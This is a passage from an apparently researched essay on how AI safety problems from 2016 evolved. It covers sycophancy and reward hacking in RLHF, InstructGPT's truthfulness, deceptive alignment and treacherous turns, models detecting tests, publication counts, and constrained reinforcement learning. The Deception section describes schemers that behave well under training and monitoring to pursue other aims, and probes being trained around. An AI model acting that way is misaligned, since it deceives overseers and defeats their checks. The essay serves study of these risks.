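Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involve OLMo 3. The big increases on the social test came with SFT. The largest late increase, nearly 12 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check. Yang and colleagues found an internal direction in each model that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In every family, the four datasets that activated it most were SFT datasets, though they didn't treat this as proof of causation.

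These results don't rule out RLHF as a cause of sycophancy. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers used preference methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study therefore didn't test the last stage of InstructGPT's training. Its results do agree with Sharma and colleagues' 2023 observation that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that human preferences don't consistently favour flattery. In three preference datasets, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

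*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) called sycophancy "one basic form of reward hacking", which would put it on the 2016 list. That description fits the Claude 2 reward model, since agreeing with a misconception earns a high score but defeats the score's purpose. It fits the rest of the evidence less well. In the same paper, Flan-PaLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, repeated users' opinions 26% more often than the model it was built from. If it learned the habit by imitation, it was hardly hacking a reward.

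### Honesty

Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, three aims they took from Anthropic researchers. An honest model, in this sense, doesn't fabricate information or mislead the user. They acknowledged that they couldn't measure honesty, because it depends on whether a statement matches what the speaker believes, and nobody could read GPT-3's beliefs, if it had any. They measured *truthfulness* instead, meaning whether the model's statements are true.

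One test of InstructGPT was TruthfulQA, a set of questions from 2021 that often lead models to repeat common human falsehoods. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The other test used tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

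Some of InstructGPT's remaining failures may come from its training prompts and feedback. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories before conceding that there was no hard evidence for them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. InstructGPT also hedged too much, saying that nobody could predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. The researchers thought this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to prefer hedged answers. The contractors' instructions also conflicted, putting helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

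The factual rows in the 2026 table are also relevant to honesty. The final versions of the three models abandoned correct answers under pressure at rates between 43% and 68%. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this, so it is some evidence of a gap between what a model can work out and what it tells people. It isn't proof, because a model may have been unsure of its first answer, and the user's arguments, which GPT-5.5 wrote, grew more elaborate and eventually included citations.

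The 2016 list has no separate entry for honesty, and it treats systems that only give their output to a person as a minor concern. A chatbot's output is its whole product, and a false answer about medicine is roughly equivalent to the robot breaking a vase.

### Deception

Deception is harder to define than a false answer. Safety researchers worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system has aims its developers didn't intend and behaves well during training because that serves those aims. It might then turn on people once they can no longer stop it, which researchers call a treacherous turn. Cotra sorted possible AI systems into saints, sycophants and schemers. A sycophant wants approval now, while a schemer uses approval to get something else later. Developers can't distinguish the three by their good ratings, since all three can get them.

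For years, the case for worrying about schemers consisted mostly of arguments. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) called it a "completely open empirical question" whether deceptive alignment would appear despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. He wanted researchers to produce small, contained examples in the lab, such as an agent that makes a treacherous turn because it has learned to hack its reward.

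Commenters on his post saw two difficulties with studying the problem this way. First, a researcher might stop an agent from tampering with the source of its reward by punishing it for getting close to tampering, but a more capable agent might gain the same abilities through harmless-looking exploration that the punishment doesn't cover. Second, if developers train a model to look truthful to a lie-detecting probe that reads its internal activity, they should expect the probe's readings to improve whether or not the model has become more truthful.

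By 2026, the Singapore Consensus highlighted the problem of models detecting when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In the 2026 essay *What just happened?*, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher doubts that Anthropic can reliably track whether even its current models are deceiving it, because the company relies so heavily on AI systems to help check other AI systems. The researcher presents this as an impression, without supporting measurements.

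Deception is largely absent from the 2016 list. The closest case is a cleaning robot that hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess, which Amodei and colleagues classified as reward hacking. They also suggested a "reward autoencoder" that would train an agent to act so that an observer can easily infer its goal. This resembles a countermeasure to deception, but they proposed it to reduce side effects, reasoning that an agent's goal is harder to infer if the agent knocks things over while pursuing it.

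### What became of the five problems

Two of the 2016 problems, reward hacking and scalable oversight, carried over into language-model research under the same names. Sharma and colleagues, for example, recommended "scalable oversight" as a remedy for sycophancy. RLHF is a partial solution to the oversight problem. A language model can't ask a person about every answer, just as the cleaning robot couldn't ask about every candy wrapper. The reward model therefore learns from a limited number of human judgements and then supplies as many scores as training needs. This reduces the amount of human judgement that supervision requires, but it doesn't help where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

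| Problem in 2016 | Closest topic in language-model research | What happened to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Sycophancy; exploiting a reward model | Kept |
| Scalable oversight | RLHF; debate; help from AI systems in judging answers | Kept |
| Distributional shift | Following instructions on unfamiliar tasks; adversarial training | Partly replaced by "robustness" and "generalisation" |
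| Negative side effects | None in chatbot training, apart from a penalty of similar form | Dropped, or used in other senses |
| Safe exploration | None in chatbot training | Dropped |

The last two rows hold for a chatbot that only writes answers. An impact measure needs an environment to protect, and safe exploration needs actions that can do damage during training. (Researchers later combined RLHF with a cost limit, under the name Safe RLHF, but the cost there is the harmfulness of the text.)

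Christiano had never expected formal measures of impact to be the simplest route. In the 2023 post, he contrasted his approach, in which people judge a system's actions by their likely consequences, with attempts to specify "low-impact" behaviour formally. He dated that view to 2015. He also thought that much of the older alignment research was necessary only if learning from human feedback took too much data. He didn't name examples in the post, but impact measures seem to fit. If people can easily mark down any plan that breaks a vase, a formula for impact adds less. The formula would still matter for damage that the people judging don't notice.

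### Why the work spread

Before about 2020, safety researchers who wanted to study general-purpose AI systems could only study hypothetical ones. Anthropic's first paper, quoted in *What just happened?*, gave the end of this limitation as the reason for turning to language models. Researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation", but now they were. Ouyang and colleagues similarly noted that their own field had relied on theory, small synthetic worlds and public datasets, and they named the gridworlds that Leike had helped build as an example.

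The experiments were also easier to run. To study side effects, researchers had to build SafeLife or a set of gridworlds, decide what counted as damage, and train agents for millions of steps. To study sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues sent text to existing assistants and reused preference data that Anthropic had already collected. They could express a user's wrong belief in one sentence and didn't need a simulator to model its consequences. They published their test questions and code, so others could repeat the work on later models.

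Even training was affordable for a company that already had a large model. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, and its supervised stage took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Together that is less than 2% of the original cost. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second.)

Research on language-model alignment also had commercial value. OpenAI's users supplied many of the prompts for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. This gave companies a reason to pay for the research whatever they thought of its importance for safety. An agent that leaves green patterns intact in SafeLife has no comparable market. The commercial interest also started an argument about what alignment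 research was for.

### Safety research or product development?

Christiano gave several reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI systems with expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that would follow if it worked. He wanted to show that the basic method was feasible and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and amplification, in which AI helpers assist a person with questions too hard to judge alone. Both need the same machinery as RLHF. He also thought researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by trying to predict them.

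He didn't think this had sped up AI much. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He later guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who had doubted impact measures in 2019, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier and was the fastest-growing consumer application on record. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3, and estimated that its success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users and, by one outside guess, had been released without RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free and convenient chatbot when the public hadn't noticed how good language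 models had become. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and put the acceleration from releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

InstructGPT provides some evidence on this point. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. *What just happened?* cites this result against Christiano, but wrongly describes that GPT-3 as having had supervised fine-tuning. It had no fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of demonstrations. More usefully, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model to the SFT version of the same size about 73% of the time, a larger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests. But the reward model was trained on the contractors' own rankings, and a preference in paired comparisons doesn't tell us whether the public would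 have ignored a chatbot without RLHF.

The essay argues more broadly that the safety motive made no visible difference to the work, and that a researcher who cared only about more capable AI would have published much the same series of papers. DeepMind's safety-minded researchers also applied RLHF to a chatbot, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, later said that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". The essay claims that, to a first approximation, the methods RLHF was supposed to prepare for never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. Sharma and colleagues offer some support for Christiano. Their study of how feedback goes wrong used models already trained with feedback, and it ended by calling for the kind of oversight he had planned to work on.

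The two sides also disagree about the effects of delaying RLHF. Christiano argued that people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and then caught up more abruptly, which he considered more dangerous. The essay replies that progress compounds, so earlier work usually brings later work forward too, and that researchers had used the same reasoning to excuse speeding up nearly every ingredient of AI. Its author doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, but objects that people who set out to make AI safer and ended up in a race to build it have mostly not explained publicly what went wrong. The essay gives Christiano partial credit for trying to explain.

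## What publication counts show, 2016 to 2026

The apparent decline in research on safe exploration and side effects described so far could mean several things. Researchers may publish fewer papers on the topic each year. They may publish as many as before while papers on other topics increase, so that only the topic's share falls. Or they may continue the same work under a different name.

Several teams have counted AI safety papers, using methods from keyword searches to having a language model read every abstract. None of their datasets gives yearly figures for both safe exploration and side effects by name from 2016 to 2026, so they don't prove that the number of papers per year fell for either problem. They are much better evidence of how fast the rest of safety research grew. A few also include some information on safe exploration, but only up to 2022 or 2023.

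### How fast AI safety research grew

A census of papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, has no category for safe exploration or side effects. It covers 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't taken place yet. A language model sorted all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 in AI safety.

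| Year | Papers on AI safety | Safety's share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (partial) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The early totals are tiny. These conferences had nine safety papers in 2019, so a topic with one paper made up 11% of their safety research. To keep that share in 2026, it would have needed 111 papers. If it had grown from one paper to 50, its share would still have fallen by more than half.

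*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. The study mainly examined how safety research treats harm to Black communities, and measured the growth of safety research as a step towards that. One language model screened 69,290 papers by title and abstract. A related model then reread the candidates and dropped those in which safety was only a minor topic. That left 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

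In both datasets, safety's share rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to about 4%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because both teams used DeepSeek models, sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, and drew on many of the same papers.

A broader definition of safety gives much higher figures. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) included work on discrimination, misinformation and factual accuracy. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords at the same three machine-learning conferences and at those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They counted roughly 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. The census has 48 papers for 2022, or 1.0%. The additional conferences explain some of the difference in counts, but they are unlikely to explain the ninefold difference in share.

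The definition of "AI safety" affects the trend as well as the level. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share of all papers rose by about a third in the keyword search and sixfold in the census. Comparing the growth of safe exploration with that of "AI safety" therefore requires choosing between these two measures.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers more research than any conference count. It found about 45,000 safety-related articles released between 2018 and 2023, with output growing by 312% over that period. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. ETO calls its figures estimates because it used a trained classifier to identify the articles, and the classifier sometimes picked wrong ones.

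All these teams decided beforehand what would count as safety. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, instead let a program group papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. From 104,482 papers at 22 conferences they obtained more than 300 topics, and those on safety and robustness had the steepest growth. In principle this is a good way to find a topic that nobody thought to put on a list. But their measure of growth needs some care. For a topic with N papers in a year, it is

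growth = (N₂₀₂₅ / N₂₀₂₃)^½ − 1

which is an average yearly rate over two years. Their collection for 2025 was incomplete, with 18,145 papers against 20,944 for 2023. A topic that kept exactly the same share of the collection would therefore seem to shrink by about 7% a year. This makes the growth of the safety topics more impressive, and it means that a slightly negative figure for some other topic would be no sign of decline.

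Their data for 2020 have a larger gap. The collection holds only 264 papers from that year for a group of five conferences that includes ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while Silva lists 3,669 for those three alone. Any growth the collection shows after 2020 would mostly reflect those missing papers.

### Agent foundations: a smaller share, the same number

A topic's share of papers can be badly misleading, as with *agent foundations* in Silva's data. This is theoretical work on what it means for a system to have goals and make rational decisions. It fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva writes that it "almost disappeared".

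The number of papers on agent foundations rose slightly, from 6 in 2020 (17.6% of 34 safety papers) to about 8 in 2025 (0.6% of 1,282). The topic's share fell because the number of other safety papers grew from 28 to more than 1,270.

The share of papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, also fell a lot, even though the number of these papers rose more than twentyfold.

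| Topic | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 | Papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | about 417 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | about 8 |

In general, a topic's share changes by the growth of the topic divided by the growth of the whole:

new share / old share = (new papers / old papers) / (new total / old total)

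Safety papers in this dataset grew about 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, so every topic that grew more slowly lost share. The total number of accepted machine-learning papers grew only about threefold, from 6,946 to 20,160. The number of agent foundations papers hardly changed, so the topic lost nearly all its share of safety papers, and its share of all accepted papers fell by about half, from 0.09% to 0.04%.

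The 2020 figure is also unstable because it is based on only 34 papers. Each paper accounts for almost 3 percentage points, so a few doubtful classifications could double or halve the apparent share of agent foundations. In 2025, each paper accounts for less than a tenth of a point. For this reason, Silva marks the shares for years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable.

This evidence doesn't show whether research on side effects or safe exploration also held steady or shrank. We would expect a steep fall in its share in either case.

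### Safe exploration in the counts

In January 2020, Juric, Sandic and Brcic published *AI safety*, for which they searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. They used a separate query for each of about a dozen topics and adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Safe exploration was one of the smaller topics, but it was growing strongly. They expected research on it to intensify, along with work on distributional shift, reward hacking and systems that people can interrupt.

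They searched every field of the database records for "AI" together with the exact phrase "safe exploration". This search would miss a paper about keeping a robot's safety violations below a limit unless it used both terms, and many such papers use "reinforcement learning" and "constraints" instead. Searching every field can also bring in papers that mention the phrase only in passing. Testing the forecast properly would require the same search for later years, which none of the later datasets includes.

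In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which groups publications into clusters based on citations between them. Toner and Acharya chose keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, including "safe exploration" under robustness. They found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters, containing 15,197 papers in total.

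None of the eight clusters was about safe exploration. The three robustness clusters contained 6,154 papers. The largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the subject's prestige had led researchers to neglect related problems.

Toner and Acharya used a version of the map from before August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Safe exploration therefore had no cluster of its own even when Safety Gym was new and impact measures were still an active topic. This is probably because papers on safe exploration cite other reinforcement-learning papers and end up in a general cluster, which Toner and Acharya warned could happen to some work on reward learning. If the topic had no cluster even at its height, its absence from a later list of categories is weak evidence that it shrank.

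*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review that used a different method, did find it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023 for papers containing both a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates and sorted them by the type of risk each addressed.

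Unsafe exploration was the fifth most common of their eight types, behind noisy data, lack of monitoring, wrongly specified systems and lack of control, and ahead of adversarial attacks. When they mapped which words occurred together in the abstracts, safe reinforcement learning formed one of four distinct groups. They found growth since 2016 in the set as a whole.

A year after ChatGPT's release, safe exploration was still a sizeable part of the peer-reviewed safety literature. But the review covers papers from many years, so a topic could have stopped growing by late 2023 and still made up a sizeable share of the total. It also left out papers tied to a single application, which probably removed much of the work on particular robots and vehicles.

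### Safe reinforcement learning after 2020

The most useful evidence on what happened after 2020 comes from outside AI safety research. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work on safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) from January 2017 to August 2022. A search of six digital libraries for "safe reinforcement learning", "safe RL", or "reinforcement learning" together with terms for risk sensitivity or risk management found 418 different papers. The review kept the 72 that proposed or extended a method, tested it in at least one experiment, appeared in a peer-reviewed venue related to AI, and gave risk a significant role in the problem or the solution.

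They didn't publish a yearly breakdown, but their list of the 72 papers gives the year of each, so the papers per year are easy to count.

| Year | Papers selected |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 |
| 2018 | 9 |
| 2019 | 10 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2021 | 22 |
| 2022, to August | 15 |

Fifteen papers in eight months is a rate of 22 or 23 a year, about the same as in 2021. Databases take time to add new papers, so the true figure for 2022 may be higher. Either way, research on safe RL grew after 2020, while two leading researchers were giving up on impact measures. Researchers in general kept working on how to train agents without accidents, whatever happened to the phrase "safe exploration" inside AI safety.

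How much of this counts as safe exploration is less clear. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues distinguished several kinds of risk. An *exploration risk* is a set of bad outcomes that the agent doesn't know enough about. For every step (s, a, s′) in the set,

K(s, a) < k and U(s, a, s′) < u

where K is the agent's confidence that it understands what action a does in state s, U is how good the result is, and k and u are thresholds. Falling into a hole is an exploration risk, because an agent that has learned where the hole is can walk around it. A *domain risk* remains however much the agent learns, as when the floor is slippery and it sometimes falls by chance. Their 72 papers deal with both kinds, and some are about losing money on investments. The yearly figures therefore describe a wider field than the one Amodei and colleagues named in 2016.

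The list also omits, surprisingly, two of the best-known works on the subject, "Constrained Policy Optimization" and the Safety Gym paper, though it includes the papers by Saunders and colleagues on human oversight, Alshiekh and colleagues on shielding, and Stooke and colleagues on an improved Lagrangian method. Safety Gym came out as a company publication, so it may not have met the peer-review requirement. The list dates each paper by its published version, so the shielding paper, which first appeared in 2017, counts towards 2018. Moving it back would change the first two totals from 2 and 9 to 3 and 8. This would make little difference to the overall trend but would greatly change any growth rate calculated from the first year.

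The 72 papers also can't show whether safe RL kept its share of reinforcement learning research. The field as a whole was growing, and the mapping doesn't give the total number of reinforcement learning papers per year.

### Papers under other headings

There is direct evidence that people who count AI safety papers sometimes put safe RL in a different category, so safe RL could be growing even while AI safety counts appear to decline.

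Silva compared the new classification with an earlier one by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had used a broader idea of safety that included robustness and all kinds of explanation. Roytburg and Miller had labelled 1,882 of the papers in both classifications as safety papers. Silva's model classified only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, 10% as ethics and 32% as general machine learning. Silva regards the last group, about 600 papers, as using the vocabulary of safety in another sense, and gives conservative reinforcement learning as the example.

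Neither classification is mistaken. Silva chose a narrow definition, based on the risks AI companies have promised to address, such as loss of control and help with making weapons. A paper on an algorithm that keeps a robot within a safety limit while it learns would therefore probably count as general machine learning in Silva's dataset and as safety in the other. Silva suggests that readers who prefer a wider definition can add the reliability class to the safety class, but the reliability class doesn't include the papers on conservative reinforcement learning either.

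The categories used to count papers also depend on when they were chosen. Toner and Acharya, like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, built on a classification that DeepMind researchers published in 2018, which lists unsafe exploration as a robustness problem. Silva adapted the safety categories from two 2025 research agendas, one by Anthropic and one from an earlier edition of the Singapore Consensus. The resulting 19 categories include scheming, with 14 papers, and biological risk, with 1, but not safe exploration or side effects. So the lack of a category presumably doesn't mean that a topic has no papers.

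For example, the SafeLife experiment by Turner and two colleagues appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, within the period and conferences covered by both the census and Silva's study. The model had to classify the paper either as general machine learning or as safety work under something like alignment training or agent foundations. Either way, the published tables would not show that a paper on side effects existed.

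### Side effects are harder to find

There is no series of publication counts for side-effect research, not even a partial one like that for safe RL. Juric and colleagues had no query for side effects and mentioned the subject once, to say that research on the side effects of pursuing an incomplete goal was only beginning. Toner and Acharya's keywords included "specification gaming" and "corrigibility" but nothing about side effects or impact. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight risk types don't include side effects. Their search could also have missed the main papers. For example, the title "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" contains none of their search terms, so they would have found that paper only if its abstract or keywords contained one.

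ETO's data have the opposite problem. ETO counts 45,000 articles as AI safety research, which it defines as work on ensuring that AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". A side effect here is any unintended direct harm from a deployed system, and the definition ordinarily includes research on biased data, explanations and malicious inputs. A death caused by a self-driving car whose camera misread a sign would count as a side effect, but Amodei and colleagues would call it a failure of robustness, since the car's objective wasn't at fault.

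The definition also excludes research agendas. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an agenda, so a strict reading of ETO's rules would leave it out.

A better count of conference papers would be fairly easy to produce. The three-conference census has public spreadsheets and code, as well as a searchable list of its 2,328 safety papers. Searching only that list would miss any relevant papers the model classified as general capabilities. A fuller count would require searching all 55,794 titles and abstracts for "safe exploration", "side effects" and "impact measure", along with newer terms such as "constrained reinforcement learning". Someone would then have to read the results, at least to remove papers about predicting the side effects of drugs. The published results don't include such a count.

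Even this series would begin in 2019, three years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Silva's data begin in 2020. Neither can show how research on the two problems rose after 2016, and both may start close to any peak. Finding out whether there was a peak would require extending the search back to at least 2015.

### Errors and omissions

The conference counts rest on a language model's reading of an abstract, and Silva tested how reliable that is. A second model, from Google's Gemma family, relabelled samples of the papers. The two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research at all. They agreed less well on whether that concern was a real goal of the paper or a side note. Their raw agreement there was 85%, but both models let most papers through, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

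κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Silva reports a κ of 0.46 for the judgement that reduced the safety candidates from 3,172 to 2,182. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.46 is moderate. Observed agreement was 85%, which implies a chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 disagreements and found that the original label was right in 29. The totals are therefore probably sound as rough figures but less exact than four digits suggest.

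The two models and the human reviewer worked from the same written definitions, so checks of this kind can't reveal a topic that the definitions leave out. If conservative reinforcement learning falls under general machine learning in those definitions, all three will put it there, and their agreement will look like accuracy.

The conference counts also leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. Juric and colleagues noted that much interesting work in the area appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, and that some organisations had decided not to publish most of their research. Leaving out forum posts affects the counts for side-effect research more than for most topics, because the debate over whether impact measures could work took place largely on a public forum. If that debate died down, the conference counts would not show it. Work could also have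 moved from forums to conferences, which would look like growth even if the total amount stayed about the same.

It would be wrong, too, to read the growth in language-model papers as a measure of how many people changed topic. The census team checked which safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder known for safety work. In 2019 the answer was 5 of 9, and in 2026 it was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could obtain. Papers with such a link became thirty times as numerous while their share fell from 56% to 16%. Most of the new papers came from people outside the established safety organisations, and many of those people had probably never worked on gridworlds or impact measures. (The team thinks it missed around 10% of the links, which is too few to change this.)

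If most authors are newcomers, the share of papers on older topics can fall even when nobody leaves those topics. Suppose ten researchers each publish one paper a year on side effects. In the first year, another ten each publish one on language models, and five years later 990 people do. Side-effect papers fall from 50% of the total to 1%, although nobody has switched topics. Some researchers did switch, but the conference counts can't separate this from the effect of newcomers because the counts don't track individuals over time.

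### Lists of research priorities

Research agendas reflect what researchers consider important at a given time, and unlike publication counts, they aren't distorted by small totals.

The change is clearer in lists of safety problems. In 2016, safe exploration and avoiding side effects were two of the five problems on Amodei and colleagues' list. DeepMind's 2018 classification still included unsafe exploration. Juric and colleagues called preventing catastrophic mistakes during training a "non-negotiable need" for systems that learn in the real world, and recommended more work on overseers that block dangerous actions. By 2025, neither problem was among the 19 categories of safety research that Silva drew from research agendas.

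The latest list of this kind is the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Casper, Mindermann et al.). More than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries contributed to it. The Singapore Consensus groups research priorities into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Neither safe exploration nor side effects appear in the table of contents or the executive summary. The most urgent items in the summary are misuse, models that anyone can download and modify, and systems that resist oversight.

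The missing heading in the agenda is fairly good evidence that the two terms lost their place among the field's stated priorities, but it doesn't measure the amount of research. It also partly overlaps with the missing category in the dataset, because Silva took categories from the 2025 edition of the same agenda.

A summary written for governments and companies will also favour systems already on the market. In 2026 those are increasingly *language-model agents*, models that can act through tools such as a browser or a command line. The Consensus has a companion report that treats agents separately, on the stated grounds that they act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to. Amodei and colleagues focused on reinforcement-learning agents for almost the same reason.

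Some of the ten principles in the companion report would also have looked familiar to them. "Least privilege", for example, means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The 2016 proposal to penalise influence, which would have kept the robot's bucket of water away from the electronics, had a similar purpose. But under least privilege a person decides in advance what access to restrict, so the protection depends on that person having anticipated the risks, whereas an influence penalty was supposed to work even in situations nobody had anticipated.

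## Constrained RL after 2020

After 2020, most technical work on safe exploration continued under the name safe reinforcement learning, in robotics, control engineering and academic machine learning. The usual method is still constrained RL, which limits a cost measured separately from the reward. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark meant to bring control engineers and RL researchers closer together by letting both groups test their methods under the same constraints and disturbances to a robot's controls, sensors and inertia. From 2023, some researchers also used constrained RL to train language models, with a cost that measures harmful text.

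### What the constraint limits

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compared seven ways of writing a safety constraint. The most popular limits the expected total cost of an episode, as Safety Gym did. This cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can easily combine the two with a multiplier, but individual episodes can exceed the limit because it applies only to the average.

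Another kind limits the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode:

P(the agent enters an unsafe state at some step) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.01, at most one episode in 100 may include an unsafe state. This constraint is hard to enforce directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to δ instead. That number is never smaller than the probability of entering an unsafe state, so any policy that meets the substitute limit also meets the original one. However, the substitute can exclude policies that meet the original limit, which can greatly reduce reward. For example, a robot that enters a danger area in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps meets the original limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5 per episode, well above 0.01.

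The strictest kind applies to every step:

P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every step t

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm whose motors have a maximum torque. Exceeding it even once can permanently damage the arm, so keeping the average torque low is not enough. Self-driving cars must always keep a minimum distance from other vehicles, and drones must stay between a minimum and maximum altitude. Engineers often enforce such limits with a separate filter that acts as a shield.

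A limit on total cost can be rewritten as a limit on each step. If an agent may incur a total cost of 25 and has already incurred 20, its next step may cost at most 5. Since costs are never negative, an agent that always stays within its remaining budget also stays within the total. Wachi and colleagues used this to show that per-step limits that change over time are more general than limits on total cost.

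They also listed published methods for each formulation and noted which have a proof of safety during training. The table counts their *online* methods, in which the agent acts in its environment while it learns.

| What the constraint limits | Online methods listed | With a safety guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 18 | 1 |
| Expected number of unsafe steps | 4 | 1 |
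| Probability of any unsafe step | 4 | 4 |
| Expected cost at each step | 3 | 2 |
| Total cost, with certainty | 2 | 0 |
| Cost at each step, with certainty, fixed limit | 8 | 7 |
| Cost at each step, with certainty, changing limit | 2 | 2 |

Twelve of the 18 methods in the first row, including CPO and the Lagrangian methods from the Safety Gym experiments, have no safety guarantee even after training. A method without a proof may still work well, and the proofs rest on assumptions. For example, one method that limits the probability of an unsafe step assumes that the system follows known linear equations, much as the water-tank shield relied on the engineers' model.

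Wachi and colleagues considered existing software libraries the easiest way to start, and noted that these mostly implement limits on total cost. Only one of the 20 online methods of that kind guarantees safety during training, which is the period that safe exploration is about, so someone who starts with a library will probably get no such guarantee. An alternative is *offline* RL, which learns from previously collected data. The agent takes no actions during training and so can't cause an accident, but it needs enough data, and somebody had to collect that data safely.

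### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues at Peking University built Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They added a racing car and a four-legged "ant" to the three original robots. They also added tasks that the agent must do from camera images, tasks in which several agents control parts of one body, and tasks in which a pair of robotic hands must throw and catch a ball without bending a finger too far. An accompanying library contains 16 algorithms. *SafeDreamer* (2023) used the benchmark to test a method that learns a model of its environment.

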